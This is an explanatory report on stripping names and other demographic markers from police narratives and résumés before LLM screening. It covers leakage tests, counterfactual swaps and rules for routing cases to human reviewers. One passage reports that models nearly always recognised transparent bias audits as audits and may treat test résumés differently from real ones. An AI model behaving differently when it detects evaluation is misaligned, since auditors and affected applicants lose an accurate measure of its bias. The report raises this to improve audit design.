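The best measurements of redaction by an LLM come from criminal justice. A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision after reading a police narrative without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Half of the state's 58 counties use bc2, an open-source tool that sends the narrative to GPT-4.1 with instructions to replace these details, as well as locations and hair and eye colour, with labels. If too much text outside the labels has changed,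 the tool rejects the output and tries again.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), bc2's developers, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, tested it on 1,067 police reports from across the US. They used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to search the redacted narratives for anything bc2 had missed. At least one item that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove remained in 3.3% of the narratives, or 6.7% when the test included locations.

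The first version of bc2 failed on 30% of narratives. It often missed police shorthand, such as "B/M" for a Black male, and foreign-language text that could reveal ethnicity. The developers corrected the prompt and then measured the improvement on the same reports, so the failure rate on new reports may be higher. However, some of the supposed misses were borderline, such as the name of a motorway. The developers also used human judgements of 103 reports to correct for GPT-5.5's mistakes. Only 25 of those reports had the 250 words needed for the main test, so the exact rates are uncertain.

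General-purpose tools for removing personal information did much worse. The table covers only names because some of the tools aren't designed to remove the other details.

| Redaction tool | Narratives with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, corrected version | 2.1% |

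The comparison favours bc2 because its developers tuned it on these reports. Even so, an employer takes a considerable risk if it installs a standard privacy tool and assumes that the tool has removed the names.

Rates per document look much worse than rates per marker, and a vendor may quote either. If misses were independent,

chance of at least one miss = 1 − recall^(number of markers)

The tool that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues described in 2021 had a recall of 97% and a precision of 93% on 30 narratives with about 100 markers each. Even at that recall, many documents could keep a marker. If the tool missed each marker independently, 95% of such narratives would keep at least one, and 26% of résumés that mention the applicant's name ten times would keep it somewhere. Misses tend to cluster in difficult documents, so the true rates are probably lower.

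The effect of missed markers depends on how often the software misses them and how strongly the model reacts to them. If a name changes the acceptance rate by 4 percentage points and 3% of résumés keep the name, the missed names add about 0.12 points to the overall gap. This assumes that the software misses every group's names equally often. Software that recognises English names better than Vietnamese ones would leave Vietnamese applicants more exposed to bias, so the check for misses should report a separate miss rate for each group.

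User complaints are a poor substitute for such a check. Prosecutors who used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports it processed, but that includes about 93,000 cases from Los Angeles, which gave no reasons for its failed reviews. Without those cases, the rate calculated from the published counts is 1.6%. Rates also vary implausibly between counties, from 3.8% in Contra Costa to 0.02% in San Luis Obispo, probably because some offices recorded incomplete redactions more carefully than others.

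Prosecutors cited prior knowledge of the case or identifying information seen elsewhere more than three times as often as they cited missed redactions. An LLM screener can fail in the same way if the applicant's name appears in the file name, the cover letter or an earlier message in the conversation.

Race can also remain easy to guess after a tool removes everything on its list, if the list is too short. Walia and colleagues had an LLM rate how strongly each kind of detail in 1,445 reports suggested that the arrested person was not White, then used the ratings to predict race. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictions ranked a non-White person above a White person from the same county. Random guessing would score 0.5.

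| Details available for the prediction | Success |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.82 |
| Those left by California's rules | 0.70 |
| Those left by bc2's longer list | 0.63 |
| Only the alleged offence and similar basics | 0.53 |

These figures assume that the redaction misses nothing. Much of what California's rules leave in place comes from locations, and the developers recommend that the law require redacting those too.

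### What happened when people reviewed redacted cases

Redaction has had less encouraging results in experiments with human reviewers than the idea suggests. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' pilot in one large US county, prosecutors read a redacted report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later they saw the full file, made the final decision and explained any change. They charged 57% of the roughly 400 cases reviewed this way and 52% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of being charged were 0.9 times as high with redaction (interval 0.6 to 1.4).

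The researchers had expected little effect because they had found no significant racial disparity in the county's previous six years of charging decisions after a similar adjustment. The interval was also wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The prosecutor made the final decision after seeing the full file, so any bias could have returned at that stage. About a third of the final decisions differed from the provisional ones, though the full file also contained new evidence that could justify a change.

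Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024), in *Blind Justice*, registered a larger test, a randomised trial of whether redaction reduces bias or has unintended effects, such as a higher charging rate for everyone. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they did not give the results.

Redaction can lower a group's chances if reviewers were favouring it. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 Australian public servants from 14 agencies to shortlist 5 of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. Everyone saw the same CVs, but a randomly chosen group saw numbers instead of names. The others saw names, and each CV that had a man's name in one set had a woman's name in another.

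Putting a woman's name on a CV instead of a number made it 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted, while a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. The wording suggests these are relative changes. If so, each is about 1 percentage point, because the average candidate had a 31% chance of being shortlisted. The largest effect was for a CV identifying the candidate as an Indigenous woman, which was 22.2% more likely to be shortlisted than its anonymous version. This was the only statistically significant result for an individual minority candidate.

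The participants knew they were in a study and that nobody would get the job, which may have made them more generous towards women and minorities than usual. When Hiscox and colleagues excluded the few who seemed to have guessed the study's purpose, the results stayed the same. They concluded that anonymous applications could set back the public service's efforts to increase diversity.

The French experiment involved real jobs and produced a much larger effect. In 2009 and 2010 the public employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and about 1,000 (62%) agreed. The service then randomly chose which vacancies would receive anonymous CVs. These CVs omitted the name, address, age, gender, nationality, photo and family details, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The table shows candidates' chances of an interview,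 from Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011), *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme*.

| Candidates | CV with name | Anonymous CV |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| All others | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Women, with a male recruiter | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| Men, with a male recruiter | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |

Anonymous CVs widened the interview gap against minority candidates from 2.4 to 13 percentage points and the hiring gap by 3.7 points. J-PAL's summary defines minority candidates as people who were born abroad or to immigrant parents, or who live in deprived neighbourhoods. Anonymous CVs did help women when the recruiter was male. With named CVs, recruiters preferred candidates of their own sex, but with anonymous CVs, male recruiters chose women more often than men for both interviews and jobs. Female recruiters had also favoured women, though less strongly than male recruiters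 had favoured men, so the effects of anonymity roughly cancelled out and women as a whole gained nothing.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations for the harm to minority candidates. One is that firms chose whether to take part, and those that agreed were already more likely to interview minority candidates than those that refused. The experiment therefore shows little about the employers most likely to discriminate. The other is that anonymity prevented recruiters from making allowances. When participating firms could see names and addresses, they gave less weight to interrupted work histories if the candidate belonged to a minority.

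Suppose a recruiter takes 10 points off for a year without work but gives 8 back to applicants from areas with few jobs. If the address is removed, the recruiter still sees the employment gap but can't tell who should get the 8 points back. Applicants from those areas then lose 10 points instead of 2, even though the recruiter now applies the same rule to everyone. Removing the gap as well would avoid this, but it would hide employment gaps for all applicants.

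An LLM screener could produce either result. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black candidates, so removing names should reduce those candidates' acceptance rate. This would also reduce the disparity, but it might not give an employer the more diverse workforce it hoped for. Something like the French allowances is also possible, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model weighed the same qualifications differently depending on the gender or ethnicity a name signalled. Before adopting redaction, an organisation should therefore run real applications through its system with and without redaction and compare each group's selection rate, because a fall in the flip rate would not reveal this kind of harm.

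## What a model can still infer from redacted text

Redaction achieves little if the model can work out an applicant's group from the text that remains. A leakage test measures the text's recoverability, meaning how accurately a model or person can infer the group from it. The tester takes redacted cases from people whose group is known, asks a model or person to guess the group, and counts the correct guesses.

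A model's correct guess about an applicant's group doesn't show that the group affects its decision. A screening model may infer that an applicant is probably Vietnamese and still give her the same score as an equally qualified applicant from another group. A leakage test therefore needs a second test that varies the remaining markers and checks whether the decisions change.

### Guessing the group, one marker at a time

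The quickest way to test what redacted text still reveals is to ask an LLM which group the applicant belongs to, with "cannot tell" as one of the options. This finds associations the model has already learned. The alternative is to train a classifier on redacted texts from applicants whose group is known. The classifier learns which words go with which group, then guesses the group for texts it has not seen. It can find patterns nobody would think to look for, but it needs hundreds of labelled examples.

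Some studies report the share of correct guesses, while others report F1, which combines precision and recall for each group. For Malay applicants, precision is the share of "Malay" guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of Malay applicants whom the guesser identifies as Malay.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over all groups, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing among four equally common groups gives about 0.25, and a model that often answers "cannot tell" can score lower.

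To find out which details reveal the group, the tester removes one type of marker after another and repeats the test after each removal. The results can depend on the order. Suppose a résumé mentions that the applicant speaks Malay and volunteers at a mosque, and either detail alone is enough to reveal her ethnicity. If the tester deletes the volunteering first and the language second, accuracy stays high after the first deletion and collapses after the second, so only the language seems to reveal her ethnicity. In the reverse order, only the volunteering would seem to. It is better to also test each type of marker alone, and to delete each type while leaving all the others in place.

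### Languages and hobbies in Singapore résumés

*Small Changes, Big Impact* used 100 résumés without names, one for each of 100 real job adverts. The researchers made 40 versions of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five of these sections for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. With the originals, this made 4,100 résumés. One section for Malay men listed Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque and gym workouts. One for Chinese women listed Mandarin, the Girl Guides, visits to an elderly day-care centre and baking.

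The models inferred ethnicity and gender from these sections, with macro-F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. In a smaller test, 32 professionals in Singapore did just as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender, so a human reviewer can also infer an applicant's group from a redacted case.

The researchers then removed the markers in a fixed order. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

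| Markers left in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone are clearly enough to reveal ethnicity in these résumés. The table can't show that they are the only clue, because they were always removed last. An employer that deleted the languages but kept references to the mosque and the Malay dance group should not expect a score near 0.130. The model inferred gender from several weaker clues, so no single deletion would hide it.

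In the companion test, 18 models compared each version with the original résumé, in both orders. The table shows the average win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Neutral | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Every rate is above 50%, probably because the originals had no extra section. The gaps between groups, which reach 6.9 points, are more informative. When the researchers ranked all eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, Chinese men came first with an average rank of 1.32, and Indian candidates came last. The models also scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Chinese men again scored highest and Malay women scored lowest, but the differences were small. When the models gave only a score, no group's average was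 more than 2.3% above or below the model's overall average.

The ranking was fairly consistent across models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the models read the same 40 sections, so they may have been responding to particular hobbies rather than to ethnic groups. For example, building custom PCs could reasonably count in favour of a software engineer. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for neutral jobs but in only 4 for mostly female jobs, so the ranking probably depended partly on how well the hobbies fit the job.

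A further test removed this problem by varying only the line that listed languages. The version with the Chinese-associated languages won most often in all four models tested. The gap between the highest and lowest group was 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini and 0.8 points in Mistral Small. None of the adverts asked for a language, but GPT-5-mini may have favoured Mandarin as a useful skill in a country where about three-quarters of the population is Chinese. That would still put Malay and Indian applicants at a disadvantage.

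Asking models for two or three sentences of explanation before the answer did not reliably reduce bias. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons, and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in how often a group reached the top score for a job. The paper suggests that explanations may amplify bias, but the gap widened in only 9 of 18 models in the comparisons and 10 of 18 in the scoring, about what chance would produce.

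### Australian résumés with identical languages

Chen and Xiao criticised the fixed order of removal and designed a test in which the languages listed on a résumé can't reveal the candidate's background. All 620 of their résumés list only English. The résumés differ only in a few lines about community involvement, activities and interests, which point to one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. These clues have three levels of strength, from explicit to faint.

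Nine open models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the models' accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. An employer therefore can't prevent a model from inferring someone's background just by deleting the languages field. A leakage test should also include faint clues, since obvious ones alone would not have shown any difference between the nine models.

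Yet the clues had almost no effect on the scores. When the models rated each résumé against a job description, any difference between minority and Anglo versions that was shared across the models was below 0.13 points out of 100. This is good evidence against a large shared bias, though opposite biases in individual models could still cancel out. The yes-or-no decisions were much less informative. The underlying résumés met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left no borderline candidates for a bias to affect.

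### What happens when the model can't declare a tie

In one of Chen and Xiao's tests, the models seemed severely biased only when they had to choose between an Anglo résumé and a minority one. The selection-rate ratio was then 0.39, roughly what results when the minority résumé wins 28% of the pairs and the Anglo résumé wins 72%. When the prompt allowed ties, the disparity vanished, and seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie.

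A forced choice records which résumé won but not by how much. Suppose a model rates the two résumés as practically equal in 96 of 100 pairs, the Anglo résumé higher in three and the minority résumé higher in one. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the win rates are 51% and 49%, and the ratio of minority to Anglo wins is 0.96. If the prompt forbids ties, something trivial has to decide the other 96 pairs, and a slight preference for one hobby over another could lower the ratio to 0.39 even though the model rates those candidates as practically equal.

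Résumé order can also decide such pairs. When forced to choose, Chen and Xiao's models overwhelmingly picked the first résumé. *Can AI Judge You?* also found that order significantly changed which résumé won. If every pair appears in both orders, order alone favours neither group, so a ratio as low as 0.39 would still require some weak preference for the Anglo text.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, which is fair for a system that scores applicants separately but less fair for one that must pick a winner from each pair. An employer with a single interview slot can't allow ties either, so a faint preference can decide who gets it. Real applicants are rarely identical, so such close calls should be less common than in the experiment. The test should handle ties the same way the live system does.

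A model that declares a tie between two candidates may still be biased. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models declared a tie in every comparison of otherwise identical candidates, whether they differed in race or in a hobby. The same models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an audit. Two résumés that are identical except for one section look much like a test, and a model may treat them differently from ordinary applications. Scoring each résumé in a separate request makes the comparison less obvious.

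### Do the two studies conflict?

In both the Singapore and Australian studies, redacted résumés still revealed ethnicity. Their results seem to conflict on whether this matters, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | *Small Changes, Big Impact* | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Markers varied | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Community involvement, activities, interests |
| Underlying résumés | 100, with deliberate weaknesses | 20, meeting every mandatory requirement |
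| Models | 18, commercial and open | 9, all open |
| Baseline in pairs | Same résumé without the extra section | Same, plus an Anglo version |
| Ties | Allowed | Forbidden, allowed or encouraged |
| Effect on outcomes | Best and worst of eight groups 6 to 7 points apart | Scores less than 0.13 points apart |

(The figures in the last row are in different units. The Singapore gaps are in win rates and top-score rates, which can move by several points when the scores themselves barely change.)

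The markers are a more likely explanation for the Singapore results than a ban on ties or the section missing from the baseline. Neither of those can explain the results, because the study allowed ties and the missing section was the same for every group. Languages alone changed the outcome in Singapore, and Chen and Xiao deliberately kept them constant. The Singapore résumés also had weaknesses, which left more room for an extra detail to change the outcome.

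The choice of models also matters. Both studies tested Qwen3-14B, and its average gap in the Singapore study was 3.9 points, among the smallest of the 18 models. Gemma-3 12B had the largest, at 12.0 points. Both are open models of similar size, so an employer can't predict the gap from those traits. The studies are compatible if languages affect some models' decisions and the remaining prose has little effect on most of them. Nobody has yet run both sets of résumés through the same models, which would settle whether this is the case.

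### Word choice as a marker

A résumé can reveal a person's gender even when it mentions no gendered hobbies or clubs. Leininger and colleagues asked several LLMs to write résumés for 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service, using 40 different names for each profile. The names were male or female, and German or Turkish. The researchers then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words.

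| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | Ethnicity guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The best clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*, and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. The redaction software had replaced *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* with one combined form but left *Fachkraft* unchanged, so the difference remained. Replacing all three with the same word would remove much of this signal, but the test would need to be repeated in case other words still indicated gender.

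The profiles were identical, so the writing models had introduced the difference in response to the name. Applicants can avoid this by leaving their name out when they ask an LLM to write a résumé. An employer that uses an LLM to summarise applications should redact them first.

Leininger and colleagues did not test hiring decisions, so it is unclear whether a screener would react to *Fachkraft*. They caution that leakage is not direct evidence of discrimination. The risk seems greatest for a system trained on an employer's past decisions, because it could learn to favor whichever words successful applicants used.

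Writing style can also affect a decision without revealing the writer's group. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared confident and hedged answers to the same interview questions and found that models consistently penalised the hedged ones. If one group tends to phrase its answers more cautiously, it will do worse even if the model never infers who belongs to it. A leakage test would miss this if the difference in style were too small to predict an individual's group.

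### Separating proxies from qualifications

In PopResume, Yu and colleagues split effects in a way that suggests how removing proxies might change a gap in scores. The table shows the result for gender when GPT-4o-mini scored software developers out of 100. Positive numbers favour men.

| Part of the effect | Points |
|---|---|
| Through education and experience | +1.63 |
| Through name and home state | −0.78 |
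| Direct | −0.88 |
| Total | −0.03 |

The total is close to zero only because men gained 1.6 points from their qualifications and lost about 1.7 for other reasons. Hiding names and states might therefore create a visible gap in men's favour.

The direct effect, which is meant to capture what remains when qualifications and proxies stay fixed, is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé did not state the person's gender or race. They conclude that models infer the attribute from details such as names and use it in the score. However, an inference from a name should count as an effect through a proxy. Their software also built every résumé from a short list of attributes, so gender could affect the text only through the name, state, education and experience, and there could be no direct effect if all four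 stayed exactly the same.

This is probably because the calculation held names and degrees only roughly constant. It sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, and put associate's and bachelor's degrees in one category. A "direct" effect can therefore include a reaction to a particular name, or even to a better degree. Holding the name fixed while changing the gender also depends on rare cases, such as men with typically female names. This may be why some direct and proxy effects are large but nearly cancel out. For accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a direct effect of +5.25 points and a proxy effect of −6.21. It is safer to rely on their sum, which includes everything that qualifications do not explain, than on either figure alone.

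### What a leakage test can certify

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) shows that unequal decisions are themselves a way of guessing the group. Take a screener that accepts 48% of men and 44% of women, and treat every acceptance as a guess that the applicant is a man. The guess is wrong for the 44% of women it accepts and the 52% of men it rejects. The average of the two error rates, called the balanced error, is 48%, slightly better than the 50% of a coin toss. In general,

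balanced error = ½ × (share of women accepted + share of men rejected)

selection gap = 1 − 2 × balanced error

If no method can guess gender from the redacted text with a balanced error below 48%, no screener that reads only that text can have a selection gap above 4 points. This limit applies to every model, prompt and threshold, including untested ones, which is a broader guarantee than a pair test can provide.

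In the German study, the classifier guessed ethnicity from Gemini's résumés with 52.1% accuracy. If no method could do better, the gap would be at most about 4 points. That condition is hard to establish because a test covers only the methods tried. This classifier looked only at single words, and an LLM that reads whole sentences might do much better.

The guarantee also covers only the gap, not the selection-rate ratio. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a classifier can have a balanced error of 50% and still show any level of disparate impact. The extreme case is a classifier that rejects everyone. Certifying the ratio therefore also requires the screener's actual acceptance rates.

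Few redacted résumés will come close to passing the test. With 87.7% accuracy for gender, the formula allows a gap in selection rates of about 75 percentage points. A screener could produce that gap if it selected people by their guessed gender, but the formula doesn't predict what an ordinary screener will do. Chen and Xiao's models inferred the background three times out of four, but their scores hardly changed. By contrast, when Karvonen and Marks varied only the college network on a résumé, two models' acceptance rates changed by 7.6 percentage points.

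If a model can reliably infer a person's demographic group from redacted text, the organisation has reason to test whether the remaining markers change the decisions. It should remove any marker that does, unless the job requires it, but can keep markers that reveal the group without affecting decisions.

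## Choosing which cases go to human reviewers

Some decisions will still be biased after redaction or a fairness instruction. An organisation can have people make those decisions instead of the model, but it first has to identify which decisions are biased. This is difficult because a disparity is measured across many cases. If a model accepts 48% of men and 44% of otherwise identical women, it has rejected some women it would have accepted as men, but a reviewer can't tell which ones by looking at individual rejections. Choosing cases for review therefore requires a signal that software can calculate for a single case.

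### Five routing rules

| Rule | Cases a person decides | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Those where swapping the markers changes the decision | Decisions that depend on a swapped marker | Bias through proxies that stay the same |
| Uncertainty | Those where the model finds yes and no about equally likely | Close decisions that a weak bias could tip | Confident biased decisions |
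| Category | All cases of a type with a large measured disparity, such as one job family | Any bias within that type | Bias in every other type |
| Adverse decision | All rejections | Everyone whom bias caused the model to reject | People whom bias favoured |
| Random | A fixed share drawn by lot | A small share of every kind of bias | Most biased decisions |

The category rule requires a reliable measurement for each category. At a 12% flip rate, detecting a 4-point gap takes about 600 pairs, so ten job families would need about 6,000. In the family with the largest measured gap, part of that gap may be due to chance. If changing the demographic markers flips the model's decision in a fifth of that family's cases, reviewers spend four-fifths of their time on cases where the markers made no difference.

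Random selection corrects very little, but it is the only rule that shows what the others miss. An employer that uses the swap rule could also send reviewers 200 randomly chosen cases in which the decision didn't change after the swap. If reviewers often disagree with the model on those cases, or disagree more often for one group, the swap rule is missing cases that need review.

### 10,000 applications and 120 hours of review

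Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, half from women and half from equally qualified men. It uses the screener from the earlier example, which changes its decision in 12% of counterfactual pairs. Software creates the swapped version of each application, runs both versions, and sends the application to a recruiter if the decisions differ. Recruiters decide 1,200 applications, which takes 120 hours at six minutes each.

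In the other 8,800 applications the swap makes no difference, so the model's decisions there add nothing to the gap between men and women. If recruiters accept both groups at the same rate, the gap in the whole pool is zero. If they favour men by 10 points in the cases they decide, the gap is 12% of 10 points, or 1.2 points, compared with 4 points without review. In general,

group's acceptance rate = share routed × reviewers' acceptance rate + (1 − share routed) × model's acceptance rate for the rest

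The pool gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. If the rule routes the same share of both groups, it simplifies to

pool gap = share routed × reviewers' gap + (1 − share routed) × model's gap in the rest

The formula also shows how biased the recruiters can be before they widen the gap. The model's original 4-point gap came entirely from the 12% of cases that flipped, so in those cases the model favoured men by 4 / 0.12 = 33 points. Recruiters who review those cases narrow the gap as long as they favour men by less than 33 points. With random routing, the limit is only 4 points.

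If the rule sends a larger share of one group to human reviewers, acceptance rates can differ even when the reviewers and the model each treat both groups the same. Suppose the rule sends 20% of women's applications and 10% of men's to recruiters, who accept 30% of the applications they see from each group, while the model accepts 50% of the rest. The acceptance rate is then 46% for women and 48% for men, because a larger share of women's applications go to the recruiters, who are stricter than the model.

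The next table compares review rules for the same 10,000 applications. Without review, the model rejects 600 people, 400 of them women, whom it would have accepted if their applications had contained the other gender's markers. Recruiters are assumed to accept half of the flipped cases from each group and agree with the model on all others.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Hours | Wrongly rejected people reviewed | Gap left |
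|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flips | 1,200 | 120 | 600 | 0 |
| Rejections that flip | 600 | 60 | 600 | 2.0 points |
| All rejections | 5,400 | 540 | 600 | 2.0 points |
| Random 12% | 1,200 | 120 | 72 | 3.5 points |

Reviewing only rejections reaches everyone the markers harmed, but it leaves half of the gap, since 400 men and 200 women whom the model accepted only because of their markers stay accepted. Reviewing only rejections also produces 300 extra acceptances, which an employer with a fixed number of interviews can't accommodate. Closing the gap requires also reviewing the acceptances that depended on markers.

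### Noise and proxies under the swap rule

The example assumed that the markers caused every flip. If the noise floor is 2%, however, about 200 of the 1,200 applications would have changed anyway. The problem grows with the number of groups. An employer that compares each application with eleven other versions, at a 1% chance of a random change each time, would flag

1 − 0.99^11 = 10.5%

of all applications even if no marker had any effect (assuming the changes are independent).

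Repeating the runs for flagged cases removes much of this noise, and placebo swaps remove more. Young and Matthews used same-group names and Vohra and Ravikiran used hobbies and neighbourhoods to audit many cases, but software could apply the same controls to a single case. The software would send the case to a reviewer only if the decision changes when the demographic group changes and stays the same under the placebo swaps. A few extra model calls cost far less than six minutes of a recruiter's time. Reviewing a noisy case has some value, because the model's decision was arbitrary, but it leaves less time for biased ones.

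Proxies are a more serious problem because repeated runs don't reveal them. The screener described earlier penalised employment gaps but had no flips, so a swap rule would send none of its decisions to a recruiter. Software can swap colleges, clubs and languages as well as names, but only if someone has listed them. If redaction has removed every marker the software would swap, the rule selects only decisions that flip at random.

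The closest test of a swap rule is Barach (2026), *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, which used logistic regressions, a simple type of statistical model, instead of LLMs. Barach trained one on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for advancing in a hiring process. For each of 14,653 test decisions, Barach set the markers for sex, race and age to the same privileged baseline and recalculated the score. The decision changed in 8.0% of cases. In 0.9%, the model rejected the original person but advanced the altered version, and Barach calls these people harmed.

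Barach then ranked all the decisions by how far the score had moved. The top 5% contained 55% of the harmed people, while reviewing 5% by group membership or at random found only 6%. The swap's advantage is partly true by definition, because the same swap determines who counts as harmed. Ranking is also less efficient than reviewing only the rejections that flipped. Those make up 0.9% of decisions and include everyone harmed, whereas ranking by the size of the shift required reviewing 54% of decisions to find 90% of the harmed people.

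To imitate a reviewer who always followed the flag, Barach changed every flipped decision to the one the altered version had received. The selection-rate ratio of women to men rose from 0.08 to 0.45, and that of non-white to white people rose from 0.39 to 0.58. Both stayed well below 0.80 because education and working hours also differ between the groups. Some of the remaining disparity may reflect legitimate qualifications, but swapping sex, race and age can't separate those from proxies for these traits.

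### Are uncertain decisions the biased ones?

An uncertainty rule needs only one run and no list of markers. It works best when the bias is weak. If swapping a marker changes the log-odds of a yes by d, the decision can flip only when the model's original probability of a yes lies between

1 / (1 + e^d) and 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

For a shift of 0.5, that range is 38% to 62%, so reviewing the closest decisions would catch every flip. For a shift of 3, it is 5% to 95%, and many of the biased decisions would look confident. In Barach's test, closeness to the threshold was a fairly good guide to which decisions flipped. Ranking by closeness put a flipped decision above an unflipped one 88% of the time, compared with 96% for ranking by the size of the shift. But many decisions are close for reasons unrelated to group membership, so reviewers would still see many irrelevant cases.

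The uncertainty rule can fail badly when a stereotype is strong. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited twelve models, most of them built or adapted to return a decision with a probability instead of written text. One benchmark contains questions about people that often can't be answered from the accompanying text. For example, one text describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part, and the question is which group uses drugs. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. One model, Clef-flash, answered "poor people" with a probability of 0.95, so an uncertainty rule would not have sent that answer to a human reviewer.

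In Clef-flash and the larger Clef, the two most biased models on this benchmark, confident answers followed stereotypes more than low-confidence ones did in 20 of 22 comparisons. Sending the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would therefore leave the worst of the bias in place. In Jev, a commercial model that one recruitment company already uses to score candidates, the low-confidence answers followed stereotypes more in all 11 categories. Low confidence was a much better sign of instability than of stereotyping. In 79 of 82 comparisons, models were less confident about answers that changed when the answer options swapped places.

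Another possible signal is an explicit "can't tell" option, with a person deciding whenever the model picks it. Jev picked it for 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, Clef-flash for 40% and a model called Laya for 3%. So the option could work as a routing rule with one model and do almost nothing with another. (These were benchmark questions, not applications, so an employer would need to repeat the test on its own cases.)

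Routing cases by uncertainty can widen gaps between groups, as tests of older classifiers show. In selective classification, a model decides only the cases in which it is confident and leaves the rest to someone else. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text. On one dataset, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it decided only the half of the cases in which it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the group where it was lowest and from 77% to 95% on the next-lowest group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

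Those two groups were types of sentence pair, not groups of people. In a test on photographs, where gender partly defined the groups, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model left more cases undecided, because confident mistakes were especially common in the worst groups. When Jones and colleagues instead used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, leaving uncertain cases undecided improved accuracy for all groups. These figures cover only the cases the model decided, so a good reviewer deciding the rest could still narrow the overall gap.

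A neutral threshold can also send one group to review more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose model has less data on historically marginalised borrowers. Its predictions for them are more uncertain, so more of their applications go to a loan officer. They wait longer and depend more on which officer they get, even if their finances are as good as other borrowers'. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. They prefer to show the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, though they don't know whether this would improve decisions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about small subgroups. Whatever rule an organisation uses, it should record what share of each group it sends to review.

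### Training the router on the reviewers

An uncertainty rule treats all reviews as equally good. Learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed, also takes into account how well the reviewer handles each kind of case. The difference lies in what the router minimises during training. If s is 1 when a person decides and 0 when the model does, then

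simple rejection: cost = (1 − s) × model's error + s × fixed charge

learning to defer: cost = (1 − s) × model's error + s × (reviewer's error + fixed charge)

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about each of two applicants. The reviewer is wrong about 20% of applicants like the first and 50% of applicants like the second. Simple rejection sends either both applicants or neither to the reviewer, because the model is equally likely to be wrong about them. Learning to defer sends only the first, as long as the penalty set for each review is below 20 percentage points. To reduce bias as well, training can penalize differences between groups in the combined system's error rates.

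Madras and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on criminal-justice and health data. They simulated the reviewers with models that had one extra piece of information. When the reviewer was strongly biased, the router sent it fewer cases overall and a different share of each group's cases. When the reviewer made random mistakes about younger defendants, the router sent it fewer of them. In that second test, the best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone. The results are encouraging for earlier classifiers, but real recruiters are unlikely to make mistakes in such a regular pattern.

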